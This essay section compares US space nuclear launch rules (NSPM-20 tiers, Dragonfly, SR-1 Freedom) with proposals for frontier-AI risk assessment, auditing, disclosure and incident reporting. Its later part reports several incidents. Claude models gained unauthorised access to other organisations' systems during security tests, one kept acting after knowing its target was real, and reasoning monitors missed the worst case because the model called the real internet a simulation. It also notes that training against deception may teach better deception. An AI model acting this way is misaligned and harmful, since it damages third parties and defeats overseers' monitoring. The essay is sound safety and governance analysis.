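President Trump signed the new policy, National Security Presidential Memorandum 20 (NSPM-20), on 20 August 2019. White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019) sorts missions into three tiers. The doses in the table are those to any one member of the public, who receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources:

| Tier | Which launches | Who approves a government launch |
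|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to 100,000 times the A2 value | Head of the sponsoring agency |
| II | More material than that; or at least a 1 in a million chance of a dose of 5 to 25 rem; or a reactor with uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | Head of the sponsoring agency, after a review |
| III | At least a 1 in a million chance of a dose above 25 rem; or a reactor with any other fuel | The President, or the White House science director, after a review |

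The A2 value comes from the IAEA's transport rules and depends on the substance. For plutonium-238, the boundary between the first two tiers is about 2,700 curies. The 1977 directive had required the President's approval for as little as 20 curies.

The memorandum also sets safety guidelines for every tier. The chance of a dose between 0.025 and 5 rem should be no more than 1 in 100, the chance of 5 to 25 rem no more than 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a higher dose no more than 1 in 100,000. The 1977 directive had set no such limits.

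Cassini would have been close to the edge of Tier III. The flyby had an 8 in 10 million chance of causing a release, plus a 2 in 10 million chance that a disabled spacecraft would hit Earth years later. If every such accident gave somebody more than 25 rem, the total would be exactly 1 in a million, before counting any launch accidents. Because the uncertainties are this large, small modelling choices could determine whether a launch decision goes to the White House.

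The dose thresholds also protect individuals better than populations. An accident that gave billions of people a tiny dose might cause many cancers without exposing anyone to 5 rem, so its probability would not move a mission into a higher tier. British regulators had dealt with a similar gap by setting separate targets for large releases.

A standing Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board replaced the panels. It reviews launches in Tiers II and III, starting soon after the conceptual design, when changes are cheaper. It can point out gaps and recommend more analysis, but "it is not tasked with repeating or conducting its own analysis". Projects can reuse an approved safety analysis of a generator if the new mission stays within the conditions of that analysis.

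Skipping a second analysis is sensible for a familiar generator, since much of it would repeat work done for earlier missions. But reviewers who only read an analysis can notice a missing accident more easily than a faulty calculation. The weather group on Ulysses, by contrast, had tested its objection with its own model.

### Dragonfly and SR-1 Freedom

Dragonfly, the rotorcraft that NASA is building to explore Saturn's moon Titan, will use a plutonium generator with eight fuel modules of the general type that Cassini carried. The modules will hold about 60,000 curies, enough to put the launch in Tier II. Whether it belongs in Tier III depends on the calculated doses.

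NASA also plans to launch a reactor. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the uncrewed Space Reactor-1 Freedom (SR-1) is to leave for Mars by the end of 2028, with engines powered by electricity from a uranium reactor of at least 20 kilowatts. NASA settled key features of the design at an October 2026 review, according to Jspace News' *SR-1 Freedom review settles a shorter reactor boom* (2026).

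The journalist Karl Grossman, a long-standing critic of nuclear-powered space missions, warns of accidents during launch and reentry (*The Nuclear-NASA Era?*, 2026). A reactor that has never run is much less radioactive than a plutonium generator, so the larger danger comes after it starts. The United States has put only one reactor in orbit so far, and controllers started it in 1965 after confirming that it would stay in orbit for more than 3,000 years. A Soviet satellite with a reactor came down over Canada in 1978.

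NASA's administrator can authorise the launch of SR-1 if its uranium is enriched to less than 20 per cent and the chance of a dose above 25 rem is below 1 in a million. The agency that sponsors the mission and founded the review board would then also judge the result. The case for a second, independent risk calculation is stronger for SR-1 than for another plutonium generator, because the United States has flown only one reactor, 61 years ago, but the board's mandate does not include making such a calculation.

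## Which institutional lessons have been proposed for AI

Engineers assessing SR-1 can look up how often valves and rockets fail, but developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have no comparable parts whose failures they can count. Several researchers have still proposed borrowing from the reactor and space industries. Many of their proposals concern who assesses the risk, who checks the assessment and what a regulator gets to see.

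### Adapting the method

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the standard method does not fit AI. An analyst can assess a power grid by diagramming its generators, lines and breakers and combining their failure rates. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts this way. Its logic comes from training rather than design, and further training changes it. The paper compares assessing a neural network to modelling a control system that might rewrite itself while running.

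Their alternative keeps PRA's scenarios but not its precise probabilities. Assessors work through a list of a system's features, such as its abilities and its means of acting on the world, and trace how each might lead to harm. They assign each scenario a broad likelihood band and one of six severity levels, and record their evidence and assumptions. When team members disagree, they compare their reasons and use the highest reasonable estimate. This guards against optimism, but combining many cautious values may be why NASA's Apollo estimates were useless. User testing of the tool had only just begun, so there is little evidence of how well it works.

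Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, had already considered what a company should do with such an estimate. A risk threshold limits the likelihood of some harm, while a capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. People care about risk itself, but abilities are much easier to measure. Koessler and her co-authors therefore advised companies to use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a system. Until risk estimates improve, they should be only one input to such decisions. The NRC had been similarly cautious about its own safety goals.

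### Specialists who doubt the comparison

Leveson (2024), an aerospace safety specialist at MIT, argued in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* that traditional analysis does not give engineers the information they need to prevent losses in complex systems that rely on software and autonomy. She wants engineers to focus less on making components reliable and more on constraining what the whole system does. Her criticism covers modern aircraft as well as AI, since software can cause an accident while working exactly as specified.

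A former ExxonMobil engineer was more pessimistic about AI in particular. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the engineer wrote that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of AI smarter than people. There is no record of earlier cases, and training can make failures harder to see. A system trained to pass tests for deception may learn to deceive more skilfully instead of stopping. The fault then stays hidden until it matters, as it did with the relays at the Kahl reactor.

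Jackson, Raman and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). They took inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study but thought that classical PRA would be of limited use for frontier AI, because analysts cannot specify in advance how such systems will fail, whereas in nuclear power and aerospace they often can. This gives those industries too much credit, since the models used for Davis-Besse and the Shuttle omitted the corroded vessel head and the foam strike on the wing. The difference between those industries and frontier AI is large, but it is one of degree.

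*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, many of them about weapons and treaties. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has many uses, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) avoids some of these objections by comparing AI with nuclear power stations instead of bombs.

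### Independent review before publication

The case for early review is based on the Reactor Safety Study, whose own review was hurried. Jackson and colleagues want independent evaluation to accompany AI risk models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of the leading AI companies' safety and security practices. Some researchers in Hatz's review would have private auditors examine a company's management and security, while a public body takes part directly in the tests that matter most for safety.

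The main obstacle to reviewing AI systems this way is speed, since the second review of NUREG-1150 took about a year and an AI system may have a successor by then. Reviewers could approve a method and its standing assumptions once, then check only what has changed in each new system. American launch policy allows something similar for familiar plutonium generators. But someone would have to recognise when the approved method and assumptions no longer applied to a new system, which is harder for AI than for a generator.

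Review before publication suits some documents better than others. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic initially regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* revised this explanation, concluding that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly.

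An outside review in July might have caught the error, but it would have delayed a warning to other developers, whom Anthropic encouraged to search their own records. Quick disclosure and later correction seem better for incidents. A company that uses a risk estimate to justify releasing a system has no comparable reason to publish the estimate before checking it.

### Separating the assessor from the promoter

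The NRC's history of the Reactor Safety Study traces the study's troubles to the Atomic Energy Commission's role as a promoter of nuclear power. AI developers have a similar conflict, since they benefit from releasing a system and know the most about what it can do. Koessler and her co-authors warn that a risk threshold may give companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates. They think regulators might still need to make their own estimates even if a company asks different people to estimate each step of a scenario.

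*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) studies five industries, including nuclear power and aviation. It suggests, as one option for policymakers, that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends that AI also adopt a separation used in aviation, where accident investigators are independent of both airlines and regulators. Without that independence, operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

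Human adversaries make this separation harder for AI than for reactors. To estimate the risk of misuse, an assessor has to know what a system can do and who might want to abuse it. Companies know more about their systems, while governments have the intelligence on possible attackers, so neither can make a good estimate alone.

A government agency may also be a promoter, as NASA is for SR-1. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that established safety engineering would find many AI systems too unsafe for military use. The AI Now Institute, which published the paper, says an unsubstantiated story about an AI arms race is helping to justify introducing these systems faster. If so, a defence ministry that took over the assessment from a company would also have an interest in the result.

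Some testing already takes place outside the companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident from its own tests of a Claude model that August.

### Rankings before totals

In 1979 the NRC instructed its staff to favour comparisons of risks over total risk figures. Wisakanto and colleagues are similarly wary of giving an AI system a single score, because it hides differences between kinds of harm. They report the estimates by category, though each is still an absolute figure and not just a rank.

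Rankings are less reliable when people are trying to cause the harm. Suppose attackers could misuse an AI system in two ways, with yearly probabilities of success of 3 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000. Blocking the likelier route would cut the total from 4 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 if the attackers who would have used it gave up. If they instead switched to the other route and succeeded half as often, the total would fall only to 2.5 in 1,000. Reactor analysts seldom have to make this correction because equipment failures, such as a broken pump, do not shift to another route when one is blocked.

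Comparing risk before and after each release can also hide growth in the total risk. Koessler and her co-authors expect that companies will usually need to measure how much a new system adds to an existing risk, such as cyberattacks. If each company counts its rivals' systems as part of the existing risk, each release may appear to add little, and a company can use its rivals' recklessness to justify its own. Regulatory Guide 1.174 partly prevents this at reactors through its limits on a plant's total risk.

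The engineer writing for MIRI also wanted companies to publish their estimate of the total risk that remains after all their precautions. No major AI company was known to have done so by December 2025. The estimate would be unreliable, but outsiders could at least ask what it was based on.

### Studying each system

Studies of individual reactors revealed weaknesses that the Reactor Safety Study could not have shown. Jackson and colleagues apply this idea to AI by assessing the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than the underlying model alone. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on critical systems such as flight controls, also begin by asking what the system is.

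Anthropic's incidents support this approach, because models from the same company behaved differently. One stopped when it recognised that its target was real, while another carried on despite knowing that its target was real. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, the model that worried Anthropic most took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. In all the incidents, the models ran without the security filters that protect the released versions, so the results do not directly describe the products customers use.

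An assessment of one AI system can become outdated quickly. The IAEA allows reactor owners a year to assess changes, but an AI system may not stay in use unchanged for that long. Jackson and colleagues want institutions that can maintain risk models over time. Living PRAs need the same maintenance, but AI risk models would have to be updated much faster.

Testing an AI system may not reveal how it behaves outside the tests. A long run without a serious failure limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, as it does for reactors, but only if the tests resemble real use and the system behaves the same way in both. If the system can recognise a test, even a perfect record is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider testing insufficient on its own.

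### Giving the regulator the risk model

The NRC never had the working models behind the Individual Plant Examinations, so it could not test their assumptions. Few of the proposals for AI address this problem directly. Koessler and her co-authors come close, since they would let regulators demand detailed information about a company's estimates and the reasoning behind them. Wisakanto and colleagues would have assessors record how sensitive each result is to its main assumptions, which would show a regulator which assumptions to question.

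The law does not yet settle what companies should hand over or how to calculate it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Its accompanying Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what that is. They say California's law SB 53 also leaves the method largely undefined. The NRC similarly let reactor owners define "vulnerability" for themselves, and the results were hard to compare.

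Publishing a risk assessment in full can help adversaries. Attackers could use a good risk model of biological weapons, for example, to find the routes most likely to work. Jackson and colleagues therefore favour tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more than others, so that dangerous details are protected but still available to the regulator.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how deeper access can help an investigation. It lets METR examine records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement was initially set for eight weeks, with a possible extension. Before the investigation had properly begun, Anthropic was gathering records for METR and found some that its first search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident. However, METR's access depended on Anthropic's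 consent.

### Collecting near misses

The NRC's precursor analysts study faults and minor events at reactors. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies report similar events. It points out that American nuclear and aviation rules require reports of some malfunctions that hurt nobody, and define these events clearly enough that operators know what to report. *Beyond Training* cites a proposal to separate reporting from legal liability, so that companies have less reason to withhold reports.

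The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but such a requirement need not cover near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, an assessment published in November 2026, has separate criteria for whether the law requires incident reports and whether the rules explicitly cover near misses and other warning signs.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that nuclear regulators could revise their rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but some researchers fear that a catastrophic loss of control over AI would leave no second chance. This makes near misses more valuable, provided that smaller failures resemble the catastrophe. There might be no near misses to study if a system behaved well until nobody could stop it.

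Precursor analysis also needs a model of what could have happened next. AI has no equivalent of a plant's event trees, but developers can rerun the same system from a chosen point in an incident, which reactor analysts cannot do. Anthropic did this with the model that had stopped its attack, and in most of the reruns it continued. The good outcome may therefore have been luck. The Lewis Committee had asked a similar question about the Browns Ferry fire but could not repeat the fire. Reruns can mislead if a system behaves differently in a simulation.

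An organisation can learn from a near miss only if someone notices it. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of behaviour this serious. The company later tested new monitors that examine a model's written reasoning, but they missed the most worrying incident. The model had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and the monitors accepted the description.
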